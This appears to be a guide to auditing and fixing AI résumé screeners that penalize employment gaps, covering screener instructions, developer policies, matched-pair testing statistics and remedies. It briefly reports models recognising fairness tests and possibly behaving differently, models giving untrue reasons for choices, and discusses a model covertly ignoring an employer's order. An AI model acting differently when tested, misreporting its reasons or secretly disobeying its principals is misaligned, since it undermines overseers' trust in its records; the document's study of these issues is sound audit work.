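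A language-model screener should compare the résumé only with the numbered requirements. It should copy out each job, course or other activity with its dates as written, without inventing months, and note any dates that conflict or are incomplete. For each requirement, it should answer "met", "not met" or "not known" and quote the words that support its answer. It should use "not met" only if the résumé contains evidence against the requirement, and "not known" if the evidence is missing or unclear. It should consider how recent an activity is only if the requirement sets a time limit, and measure from the last time the applicant did it, whatever they did afterwards. Neither time without paid work nor the presence or absence of an explanation for it should raise or lower any finding, and the screener should not guess the reason or mention it. It should give relevant skills the same credit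 wherever the applicant gained them. For each "not known", it should write one question that would settle it, without asking why the applicant was out of work. It should leave the decision to the recruiter.

A good response to this instruction would look like the table.

| Requirement | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of payroll for 100 or more people | Met | "Ran monthly payroll for 900 staff", March 2016 to June 2023 |
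| Payroll work since December 2023 | Not known | "process weekly timesheets", July 2025 to present, which may or may not include paying wages |
| Spreadsheets | Met | "Built overtime reports in Excel" |

The question for Pruitt is whether her current job includes calculating or paying wages. If she says yes, she meets all three requirements. If she says no, she misses the second, as her colleague would. The findings would be the same if her résumé mentioned her father's stroke.

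If the recruiter decides that the applicant's seven years of hospital payroll make up for the missing recent work, the record should show that the applicant did not meet the requirement and that a named person waived it. Roy and colleagues recommend recording waivers separately from findings, because otherwise a later reviewer cannot tell whether an applicant advanced because of her qualifications, an exception or an error. The employer could also see from these records whether it waives the three-year limit so often that it should drop the limit.

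A model may not follow an instruction like this one, so the employer has to test whether it does.

### Should an explained gap score higher?

Many recruiters would say that a screener should consider an applicant's explanation for an unusual work history. An explanation seems honest, and it can remove a worry, as when an applicant says that the whole office closed. Ignoring a good reason that the applicant has bothered to give also seems unfair.

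A screener that rewards applicants for explaining a gap can't verify the explanation, and the people with the most to lose from giving one are often those the law tries to protect. The reward also exposes applicants who stay silent, because their silence becomes evidence of why they were out of work. Suppose 100 applicants have a 14-month gap, of whom 80 were laid off or caring for someone and 20 were ill or in prison. If nobody gives a reason, an employer can infer only that a given applicant has a 20% chance of having been ill or in prison. If explanations earn points, perhaps 64 of the 80 will explain, while none of the 20 will. Of the 36 applicants who stay silent, 20 were ill or in prison, so the chance for each rises to 56%.

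An explained gap should therefore get the same score as an unexplained one. An applicant may still want to explain a gap to the people who read the résumé later.

### Is it safe to ask for a reason?

Asking "Why were you out of work?" can draw out medical or family details that the employer may have no right to request. If the employer then rejects the applicant, it may have trouble proving that those details made no difference. A chatbot that asks every applicant with a gap this question creates the problem on a large scale.

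An employer can ask more directly about almost anything it legitimately needs to know. For example, it can ask whether a licence is current, which payroll programs the applicant has used since 2024, or whether they can work the advertised shifts. It can also invite applicants to mention any unpaid work or study relevant to the requirements. It should ask every applicant these questions, because asking only people with gaps would give them an extra hurdle.

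Some employers, such as those hiring for security work, may have to account for every month of an applicant's recent past. A trained person can check this separately after the screening, so that the reasons for any gaps never reach the model that compares applicants.

### What if the employer orders the model to reject every gap?

An employer might tell the model to reject anyone with a gap of more than six months. One can reasonably argue that the model should obey, because the employer is responsible for its hiring policy, such a rule is often legal, and a model that overruled its users would impose one developer's idea of fairness on thousands of companies. But the rule may illegally exclude some applicants, who will probably never learn why they were rejected.

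If an employer orders the model to penalize résumé gaps, the worst response would be to accept the order and secretly ignore it, because the employer could then no longer trust any of the model's records. Obeying without comment is also a poor response, since the person who wrote the rule may not have thought about carers or people recovering from an illness.

If an employer tells the model to reject anyone with a gap longer than six months, the model should say that the rule is not tied to any job requirement and may be unlawful for some applicants. It should then complete the normal assessment and separately mark the applicants the rule would exclude, leaving a person to reject them. A strong applicant's record would read "meets all requirements; excluded by the employer's six-month rule". A manager who sees 40 such entries has a reason to reconsider the rule. The model should refuse an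 order that targets a protected group, for example by rejecting only women with career breaks. It should also refuse if it knows that local law forbids the rule, though it often won't know where the job is.

Employers should not count on models to object to inappropriate hiring orders. In one test by Roy and colleagues, an authorized administrator ordered exceptions for individual applicants, including the rejection of people who met every requirement. Three of the four models complied every time. The researchers counted this as success because they were testing whether models respect an organization's chain of authority. They note that a model can be correct to follow an administrator's order by that standard even when the order is an inappropriate hiring practice. They did not test an order about résumé gaps.

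A refusal would not protect applicants for long, because the employer could set the same rule in its applicant tracking system without a language model.

### What developers' policies say about hiring

The policies of the main model developers restrict automated hiring, but none of those described here mentions employment gaps.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* classes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as high-risk. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before the employer acts on it. The employer must also clearly tell the applicant that it used AI, though it needn't name the model. The policy lets some favourable decisions go ahead without review, such as paying an insurance claim,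 but not hiring decisions, so a person must review the applicants an employer advances as well as those it rejects.

Anthropic's high-risk requirements now apply to anyone who uses its products to make such a recommendation. This is stricter than in August 2025, when Anthropic said the requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, and not to dealings between businesses.

The requirements have an exception that affects gap filters: they don't cover a fixed rule if the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". An employer that had Claude reject every applicant whose computed gap exceeded six months could argue that it didn't need a reviewer or a notice, while one that asked for a careful assessment would need both. The argument would be weaker if the model had to interpret unclear dates. The law and the policy's ban on discrimination would still apply.

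OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. They also forbid evaluating people on the basis of personal traits, which includes "inferring sensitive attributes". A screener that guesses an applicant's gap came from depression would probably break that rule. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not specifically require telling applicants about the use of AI.

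Microsoft has similar rules in its code of conduct for business customers. The April 2025 version requires human oversight of any application that may have a consequential effect on someone's employment opportunities, and it bars customers from inferring sensitive information about people without their explicit consent. Customers must also disclose when AI has generated a decision. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm a person's rights, and gives employment as an example. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in providing employment.

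Anthropic's policy forbids soliciting private information, including health data, without permission. It is unclear whether a chatbot would break this rule by asking about a résumé gap, since the applicant chooses what to answer. Asking about the job requirement instead avoids the problem.

The policies don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each applicant. A recruiter who spent 15 seconds on each of 900 rejections would finish in under four hours and would hardly have had time to read the résumés. Anthropic's requirement of "meaningful" review seems to rule this out, but an employer using another company's model could more easily claim to have complied.

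## How to test a screener for a gap penalty

A team can test a screener by giving it matched pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap and counting how often the decision changes. The résumés should go through the employer's whole system, including the parser and any fixed filters, because a penalty can come from any part of it.

Scoring costs little. At the prices that Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scoring three versions of 400 résumés five times each (6,000 scores) costs about $5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $58 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the work is writing and checking the résumés.

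### Measure the noise first

The same résumé can get different scores from the same screener. *Humanless Resources?*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two commercial hiring platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. The group posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, so the CV could have passed or failed under the pass mark of 6 that the group set in a later round. Manatal gave eight of ten copies of a technologist's CV the same score, but it gave one copy of a ChatGPT-written CV 55% and another 78%.

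Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation "may involve some variability" and that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. Both points are fair, but a tester who compares only one pair of CVs can't tell this variation from a gap penalty. Anyone with an employer's trial account can repeat the test on a vendor's product by following the steps in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026).

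Newer models are also noisy. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times with four systems. JEV and Laya are "decision models", which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text.

| System | Typical spread of one CV's scores (standard deviation, out of 100) | Fit/not-fit labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Usual top-five CVs missing from a run's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
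| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers added a name or a line about sex, ethnicity or origin, GPT-6 Luna dropped between 25% and 50% of the original top five. An auditor who ran the test once might have called that discrimination, but just scoring the same CVs again changed about 30% of the top five.

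Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fully solve the problem. Ul Haq and colleagues note that the GPT-6 models accept only the default temperature when reasoning is on, and other models' outputs can vary even at zero.

The team should therefore score every unchanged résumé at least five times before it adds any gaps. If a résumé advances in a proportion p of runs, the chance that two runs disagree is:

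chance of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Two runs of a screener on the same résumé will disagree 18% of the time if the résumé advances in 90% of runs, and 50% of the time if it advances in half of them. This noise is greatest for résumés near the pass mark, so the team has to measure it on the résumés it will use in the test.

With GPT-6 Luna's spread of 4.1 points, noise alone gives the difference between two single scores a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, so a six-point drop in one pair is weak evidence of a gap penalty. Averaging the difference over 400 pairs reduces this noise to about 0.3 points.

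### Choose résumés near the pass mark

A gap can change a decision only if the applicant was close to the pass mark. Someone who scores 95 when the pass mark is 70 will probably pass with or without a gap. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Thought Branches*, when they studied how a small model, Qwen3-8B, decides whom to interview. They ran every prompt 100 times and kept eight whose answers varied, with an average of 46% "yes".

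For a gap test, the team could score several hundred résumés without gaps and keep the 200 whose average scores are closest to the pass mark. It should then score those résumés again and use only the new results. If the team instead kept résumés that advanced in the first run and used that run as the no-gap result, some of them would have advanced by chance and would fail a second run. The versions with gaps would then do worse even if the screener ignored gaps.

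A smaller set of clearly strong and clearly weak résumés is also useful. Yashwant and colleagues include applicants who don't match the job, so their audit can detect a change that wrongly promotes someone as well as one that wrongly demotes someone. The team testing the screener should report results for these résumés separately, because the effect is larger near the pass mark than among applicants in general.

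### Why adding a gap changes something else

The main difficulty in designing the test is that a gap can't be added to a career without changing something else:

career span = months worked + months out

Lengthening a résumé gap without changing the total span of the career reduces the applicant's experience. Keeping the experience the same requires an earlier start, which suggests an older applicant. A team that builds only one kind of résumé pair can't tell whether a difference in the screener's scores comes from the gap or from the other change.

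Building both kinds of pair solves this problem. The table shows both for Joanne Pruitt. Her current job is now in payroll instead of bookkeeping so that all three versions show recent payroll work.

| Version | Hospital payroll job | Current payroll job | Months worked | Months out | Career span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | March 2016 to June 2023 | July 2025 to present | 105 | 24 | 129 |
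| Filled | March 2016 to June 2025 | July 2025 to present | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| Late start | March 2018 to June 2025 | July 2025 to present | 105 | 0 | 105 |

In the late-start version, any graduation date also has to be two years later, or a new gap will appear between her studies and her first job.

Suppose the average scores are 70 for the gap version, 76 for the filled version and 73 for the late start. The differences have these parts:

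filled − gap = gap penalty + value of 24 more months of work = 6

late start − gap = gap penalty + penalty for starting two years earlier = 3

If extra experience never lowers a score and an earlier start never raises one, the gap penalty can't be larger than either difference, so it is at most three points. Comparing the filled version with the late start doesn't narrow this down, because the result is just 6 − 3, which leaves two independent comparisons for three unknown effects.

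The late-start comparison is the better main test. If the score drops, less experience can't be the cause. The only explanation other than a gap penalty is a penalty for apparent age, which the employer would also need to fix.

A fourth version can help separate the effects. Pruitt manages a shop from July 2023 to June 2025, so she has the same amount of payroll experience and the same start date as in the gap version, but no gap. The shop job does add some text and general work experience. This version is especially useful for testing current gaps, because a person who is still out of work also has less recent practice. The shop manager has been away from payroll for just as long, so time away from payroll can't explain a lower score for the person out of work.

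#### What to vary

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Length | 6, 12, 24 or 48 months |
| Position | Current or past |
| Reason stated on the résumé | None, layoff, family care, illness, training or prison |
| Sex implied by the name | Woman or man |

Testing every combination would take 4 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 96 versions of each résumé with a gap, plus the versions without one. A small team should start with one combination, such as an unexplained past gap of 24 months under a woman's and a man's name. It can then change one feature at a time. Comparing "none" with each stated reason shows whether an explanation helps or hurts. The explanation should be a short dated entry in the work history, since an unusual personal statement may affect the score for other reasons.

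A script should confirm that each pair of résumés differs only where intended, and recalculate the months worked, months out and career span. Someone should also read a sample. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues checked 80 pairs of AI-written résumés by hand and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed in the summary but not elsewhere.

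If a language model writes the test résumés, a model from a different family should score them, as Yashwant and colleagues recommend, in case a model favours its own style. Castleman and colleagues found no consistent favouritism of this kind, but some models did noticeably worse on résumés written by Claude than on those written by Gemini, so it is sensible to have two different models write the résumés.

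### Add edits with a known answer

The team should also test control edits, which should make no difference to the result. If it adds "Full-time carer for my father, July 2023 to June 2025", it should also test an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one about singing in a choir. An unexplained gap adds no text, so a suitable control is a harmless change of dates, such as moving the switch between two jobs by a month.

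Scoring the same CV repeatedly can't replace these controls. Laya gave identical CVs identical scores, yet adding one line with a name or a demographic detail pushed 12% to 24% of the original top five out of the shortlist. This happened even when the line indicated one of the researchers' reference groups, so much of the effect came from adding any line at all.

Extra text can also help an applicant. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared the same résumés with and without a section on activities and interests. When nine open models had to choose, they picked the version with the section in about 59% to 65% of comparisons. The highest figure was for a neutral section with no sign of ethnic background. If a test adds an explanation for the gap to only one version, a model could therefore pick that version because it is fuller, rather than because of what the explanation says.

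The effect of adding a gap can also be compared with the effect of changing layout or wording. In Chen and Xiao's separate study of presentation, simulated errors in layout and text extraction changed one small model's verdict on two candidates in 47% of comparisons, and wordier text changed it in 25%. If adding a gap changes no more decisions than such edits do, and helps the candidate as often as it hurts them, the test has found instability but no gap penalty.

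The team also needs to test a gap that should change the result. It can take a vacancy that requires payroll work within the past three years and give Pruitt a current gap of four years. The screener should find that she doesn't meet the requirement. If her result stays the same, the screener may not be using dates at all, and the lack of a penalty for other gaps is not evidence of fairness.

A team can test whether its analysis would detect a real gap penalty by subtracting three points from every score in the gap version and checking that the analysis finds the drop. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used this approach in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, adding artificial differences to rankings of medical patients. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48. They estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

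### Use the employer's own question

A test should ask the model for the same kind of answer the employer uses, because a model can react to a résumé change in one answer format but not in another. In the study by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, the model still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. In *Beyond the Name*, most models shortlisted everyone, which left no differences to measure.

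When models score applicants, a pass mark that suits one model may not suit another. Roy and colleagues found that the pass mark that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that replaces its model but keeps the old pass mark could therefore change who gets through, even if the new model treats gaps the same way.

The order of the résumés can also skew a side-by-side comparison. All four models in that study chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. But when Vohra and Ravikiran had five models rank four applicants, those listed first did slightly better. A team that has to use comparisons should show the model every pair in both orders.

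The test should also allow ties. When Chen and Xiao forbade them in *Beyond the Name*, comparisons with an Anglo applicant produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The effect disappeared when the models could call a tie, and seven of the nine models did so in at least 94% of comparisons.

Ties can be misleading too. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A model given Pruitt's résumé beside an identical one without the gap could also recognize the test and behave differently from usual. Scoring the two versions in separate sessions avoids this.

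If the employer ranks applicants, the team can place each version of the résumé in the same pool of other applicants, one version at a time, and record whether it makes the shortlist.

Switching from separate ratings to rankings doesn't always change the conclusion. Earlier work found that models favoured minority applicants in separate ratings but penalized some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this and found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage. But they tested names, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison for gaps.

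### Count the decisions that change

Suppose a team gives each of 200 base résumés a woman's name and a man's name, which makes 400 matched pairs of a gap version and a late-start version. The team scores every version once, as the employer would, and compares the two scores in each pair.

| | Gap version advances | Gap version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-gap version advances | 160 | 52 | 212 |
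| No-gap version rejected | 20 | 168 | 188 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

Adding the gap turns 52 passes into rejections and 20 rejections into passes:

net penalty = (52 − 20) / 400 = 8 percentage points

flip rate = (52 + 20) / 400 = 18%

The net penalty is the drop in the share of résumés that advance, from 53% to 45%. The flip rate also includes noise. If scoring the unchanged résumés twice reversed 10% of decisions, with 20 changes in each direction, those reversals would raise the flip rate but cancel out in the net penalty. A high flip rate alone therefore shows that a screener is unstable, which is a serious fault, but not that it penalizes gaps.

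McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 328 pairs in which the decision stayed the same. If the gap had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the 72 changes should split roughly 36 to 36. The statistic is:

McNemar's statistic = (52 − 20)² / (52 + 20) = 1,024 / 72 = 14.2

If the screener had no gap penalty, a result at least this large would occur about twice in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the net penalty runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the test provides good evidence of a penalty but only a rough estimate of its size.

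The calculation treats the 400 pairs as independent, but each base résumé appears twice, under two names. If the results for the two names have a correlation of 0.3, the statistic should be divided by about 1.3, which gives 10.9 and a p-value of about 0.001. The bootstrap is a simpler way to handle this by computer. The program draws 200 base résumés at random, with repeats allowed, keeps both pairs for each one, recalculates the penalty, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated penalties is the confidence interval.

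For a screener that gives scores, the team should also report the average difference in points, with a bootstrap interval.

### Does the penalty differ between women and men?

Suppose the changes in the example divide like this:

| Name | Pairs | Pass to reject | Reject to pass | Net penalty | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's | 200 | 32 | 8 | 12 points | 14.4 (p ≈ 0.0001) |
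| Man's | 200 | 20 | 12 | 4 points | 2.0 (p ≈ 0.16) |

It is tempting to conclude that the screener penalizes women's gaps and not men's, since only the first result is statistically significant. But that compares each penalty with zero. The team has to compare the two penalties with each other:

difference = 12 − 4 = 8 points

standard error of each penalty = √(changes − (pass to reject − reject to pass)² / pairs) / pairs

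This gives 3.0 points for women and 2.8 for men. If the two sets are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 2.8²), or about 4.1 points. The 8-point difference is therefore about 1.95 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The result suggests that a gap hurts women more than men but doesn't establish it. About 840 pairs would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

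Each base résumé appears under both names, so the team can calculate the difference between the two gap effects for each résumé and bootstrap those 200 differences. This removes some of the variation between résumés.

The test should use several names for each sex. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of the surnames they tested, but GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Such differences can occur in either direction and are weak evidence about how a model treats a group, even if they look alarming on their own.

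This test measures something different from the impact ratio, because a screener could select women and men at the same rate and still penalize women more for the same gap.

### Check that the screener recognizes qualifications

A screener that picked applicants at random would show no gap penalty, so the team also needs to test validity, or how well scores track the ability to do the job. Employers seldom know how rejected applicants would have performed, so Castleman and colleagues build pairs of résumés for which the right answer is clear. If one résumé has everything the other has plus an extra relevant qualification, the screener should prefer it. If both have the same relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal.

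They generated résumés that met the requirements in real job advertisements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones. The table shows how often some of the models chose the better résumé. Paired figures are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99% |
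| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% |

Most models typically erred by calling a tie when one candidate was stronger. The median model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors. An employer that sends ties to a recruiter would lose little from false ties, but one that treats a tie as a rejection could lose good applicants.

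The team can also use these edits to express the gap penalty in terms that mean more to a hiring manager than points out of 100. In the example from Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 took off 12.5 points for three missing requirements, or about four points each. If the same screener took off four points for a gap, the gap would count about as much as one missing requirement.

Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. Accuracy was nine percentage points lower on average on real résumés from an online forum than on the artificial ones. The checks also don't test whether the employer's list of requirements is correct, so a screener can pass by faithfully applying a requirement that has no bearing on the job.

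### Reading the model's reasons

Many screeners explain their scores, but an explanation can leave out what changed the decision. Searching explanations for the word "gap" would be much easier than building matched pairs, but it could miss a penalty. Castleman and colleagues found that some of the reasons models gave for choosing between equally qualified applicants were untrue, such as "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting.

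*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a systematic way to look for hidden influences. Its software edits one feature of an application and applies McNemar's test to the decisions. Where the decision changed, it checks whether the model cited that feature as a reason; repeating a fact from the résumé doesn't count. It flags cases where the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. Among seven models making interview decisions, signs of sex or race shifted the share of applicants accepted by about three to five percentage points in the flagged cases.

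Macar and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned a candidate's race or sex, but the name affected how often it made certain favourable or unfavourable remarks about the same résumé. Differences in these remarks accounted for an estimated 78% of the name's effect. Each explanation could look reasonable on its own. A model might likewise never mention Pruitt's gap but call her skills "out of date" more often when her résumé shows one. To detect this, the team would have to count such remarks over hundreds of pairs.

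Conversely, a model may criticize a gap that has little effect on its decision. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a third experiment on gaps in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, in addition to those by Veldanda's and Bhatnagar's teams. They added career gaps with family, health or layoff explanations to real CVs, and had groups of language-model agents act as hiring committees. The gaps led to sceptical comments and requests for further checks, but not to large differences in who was hired.

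An explanation that mentions a gap still matters when the model did not penalize it, because a recruiter who reads the explanation may do so. The team should therefore record how often explanations mention a gap, but use the matched pairs to determine whether the gap changes the result.

### Other ways a test can mislead

- The test may be too small. With a flip rate of 18%, 400 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a net penalty of about six points, but a two-point penalty would take about 3,500 pairs. "No significant penalty" should always come with the confidence interval.

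- Repeated runs are not new pairs. Scoring 80 pairs five times gives a more precise result for those 80 résumés, but it doesn't provide the evidence of 400 different ones.

- Testing many kinds of gap produces false alarms. Among 20 comparisons with no real effect, one will be significant at the 5% level on average. The team should name its main comparison before it sees any results and use a stricter threshold for the rest. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons.

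- The groups may have different résumés. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find that a change of wording lowered the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white applicants. The two groups had received different applications, and when the researchers compared like with like, the effect shrank to 0.01.

- Opposite effects can cancel out. If a screener adds three points for family care and subtracts three for illness, the average over both reasons is zero. The results for each reason need their own row.

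- A score may not determine the outcome. On Talenteria, Privacy International set a rule to reject anyone who scored below 6. The system moved two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 to the rejected folder, but left others with the same score out of it. The team has to record what happened to each application as well as its score.

- The product may change after the test. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since moved from a model of the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 and updated its scoring. A new model, prompt, parser or pass mark can change how a screener treats gaps, so the team should keep its résumés and run the test again after each change.

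## What to change when a test finds a penalty

An employer whose screener penalizes gaps should first find out which part of the system causes the penalty. If the cause is a six-month gap filter, the employer can delete it in minutes. A penalty from the model is harder to remove. The options, roughly from easiest to hardest, are to hide the dates, rewrite the instructions, score each requirement separately, retrain the model or edit its internal workings. Almost all the evidence for these remedies comes from human employers or from other kinds of bias, so the employer should rerun its matched pairs after each change.

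### Hide the dates

The best evidence on hiding dates comes from a field trial in the United Kingdom, reported in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*. Kristal, Nicks and colleagues sent 9,022 applications, one per employer, between October 2019 and March 2020, for eight kinds of job, from warehouse operative to finance manager. The fictitious applicant, Sarah Smith, was always a mother with nine years' experience in two jobs.

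Her résumé came in four versions. One showed she still had a job. Two showed a current gap of two and a half years, one unexplained and one saying she had left to look after her children. The fourth gave the length of each job, such as "4 years", instead of its dates, so employers couldn't tell whether she had a gap. *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention* (Nicks, Hardy and colleagues, 2021), a report on the same trial, gives these callback rates, adjusted for location and working pattern.

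| Résumé | Callback rate |
|---|---|
| Dates, unexplained gap | 32.9% |
| Dates, gap explained by childcare | About 33% |
| Dates, no gap | 35.0% |
| Years in each job, no dates | 37.7% |

Listing years of experience instead of dates raised callbacks by about 15% over dated résumés with a gap and by about 8% over dated résumés without one. The 15% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8% increase is less certain. Kristal and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but in the other report, Nicks and colleagues found that it was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The cover letters also differed, because the employed applicant's mentioned her current job. She was about to move from another city, so employers may have worried about how soon she could start.

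The two-point difference between dated résumés with and without a gap was not significant either. Hiding the gap therefore probably accounts for only part of the benefit. Follow-up experiments suggest that the new format also draws attention to experience. In one, 761 people rated an applicant who had ten years' experience and no gap. Those who saw years worked instead of dates rated the applicant about two points higher out of 100. They later recalled an average of 9.4 years of experience, compared with 8.4 among those who saw dates.

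The trial tested human employers, not models. A recruiter who spends a few seconds on a résumé may not add up the dates, but a language model processes all of them. Removing the dates should weaken a model's response to a gap, though a model might mark a résumé down because the dates are missing. The trial excluded vacancies that required applicants to enter dates, so it doesn't show how employers with such forms would respond.

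An employer can have software replace the dates on every résumé with lengths of employment before the model receives it, so that the format doesn't make any one applicant look unusual. Joanne Pruitt's résumé would then list seven years and four months at the hospital and one year and five months at the building firm. The format may not suit everyone. Kristal and colleagues tested applicants with five to fifteen years' experience and warn that "1 year" could look less impressive than a pair of dates.

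Removing dates also hides how recent each job was. The payroll job that Pruitt wants requires payroll work since December 2023, and a screener that has only the length of each job can't check that. The employer should check any time limits and expiry dates before the dates are removed, and give the scoring model only "met", "not met" or "not known" for each.

#### Why redaction leaks

A model may still detect a gap. If Pruitt's résumé lists a college graduation in early 2016 and eight years and nine months of work, about two years are missing. A phrase such as "returning to work" would also reveal the gap.

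A September 2026 study, *Beyond the Name*, shows how much information can remain after redaction. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés with no names and identical language skills. The résumés differed only in a section on activities and interests, which contained signs of one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. Nine models had to identify the background or answer that they couldn't tell. They were right about 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest.

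The same models' suitability scores hardly changed, and any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. A leak therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the information, and the study concerned ethnic background, not gaps. Still, an employer can't assume that redaction has worked just because the dates are gone. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about disability, which a model may be able to infer from other details after the employer has hidden it.

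A team can use the method to check its own redaction. It can give the model redacted résumés, half of them from people with a gap, and ask it to identify which ones those are. If the model is right much more than half the time, the résumés still contain clues about the gap. The team can then use the matched pairs to check whether those clues affect the scores.

### Rewrite the instructions

Telling a model to ignore gaps is easy, but the instruction may stop working when other parts of the prompt change. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions against bias by race and sex, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple prompts, the instructions kept bias close to zero.

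The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions against bias were still in the prompt, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 points to 11. Where the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

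The effect of each prompt detail was hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture, three commercial models' yes-or-no answers differed by 6 to 9 points between races. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the difference, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity had little effect.

Karvonen and Marks studied race and sex, not gaps, but they argue that if biases developers have worked to remove come back this easily, less studied ones probably persist too. There is some reason to take that inference seriously for gaps. In the 2023 tests by Veldanda and colleagues, a general equal-opportunity statement reduced Claude's penalty for pregnancy much more than its penalty for parental leave in construction.

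An instruction should explicitly mention time out of work, and the team should test it within the full prompt, including any text about the company.

### Score each requirement separately

Separate scores can show which part of an assessment a penalty comes from. Suppose a screener gives Pruitt these scores in a matched pair:

| Item | With the gap | Without the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll experience | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
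| Spreadsheets | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Professional commitment | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Total | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |

The whole six-point penalty comes from "professional commitment", which a résumé can't really show. The employer can delete that item and keep the rest.

There is some evidence that separating the scores reduces bias, though it comes from an experiment on a different irrelevant detail, the applicant's attitude to AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés so that the same person sounded trusting, neutral or sceptical about AI, or didn't mention it. All seven models they tested preferred the neutral version to the sceptical one, although the sceptic only wanted people to check AI's work and keep control of decisions.

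Ordinary instructions against bias only partly solved the problem. A prompt that separated the applicant's attitude from the assessment of merit worked better. The equivalent for gaps would be to have the model record them in a separate field that the software leaves out of the total. This could backfire by making the gap more prominent, and recruiters who saw the field might hold the gap against the applicant. The team should hide the field from recruiters and compare the results with those from a prompt that tells the model not to mention gaps.

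The model should also score each résumé alone, as models did in Chen and Xiao's study of presentation, so that the order of the résumés and the strength of other candidates can't affect the score. Another easy change to try is having the model summarize the résumé first, although this may have worked in the 2023 tests partly because many summaries left out the parental leave.

### Retrain the model

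An employer can retrain its own model but has to ask the vendor to retrain a screener it bought. Retraining should start with the label, because a model that predicts recruiters' decisions will keep reproducing their penalty for gaps. Results from a work sample would be a better label. If the records include few people with long gaps, the employer can give the work sample to randomly chosen applicants whom the screener would reject and add their results to the training data.

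When the employer has no better label, the method that Pope and Sydnor propose offers a way to remove a penalty without losing other useful information. The developer keeps the gap in the model during training, so that other features don't absorb its effect, and then gives everyone the same gap when the model scores them. In the earlier example, a model added 0.2 points for each month worked and subtracted 0.5 for each month of a gap. With the gap set to zero for everyone, the scores are:

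Pruitt: 0.2 × 105 − 0.5 × 0 = 21 points

her colleague: 0.2 × 129 − 0.5 × 0 = 25.8 points

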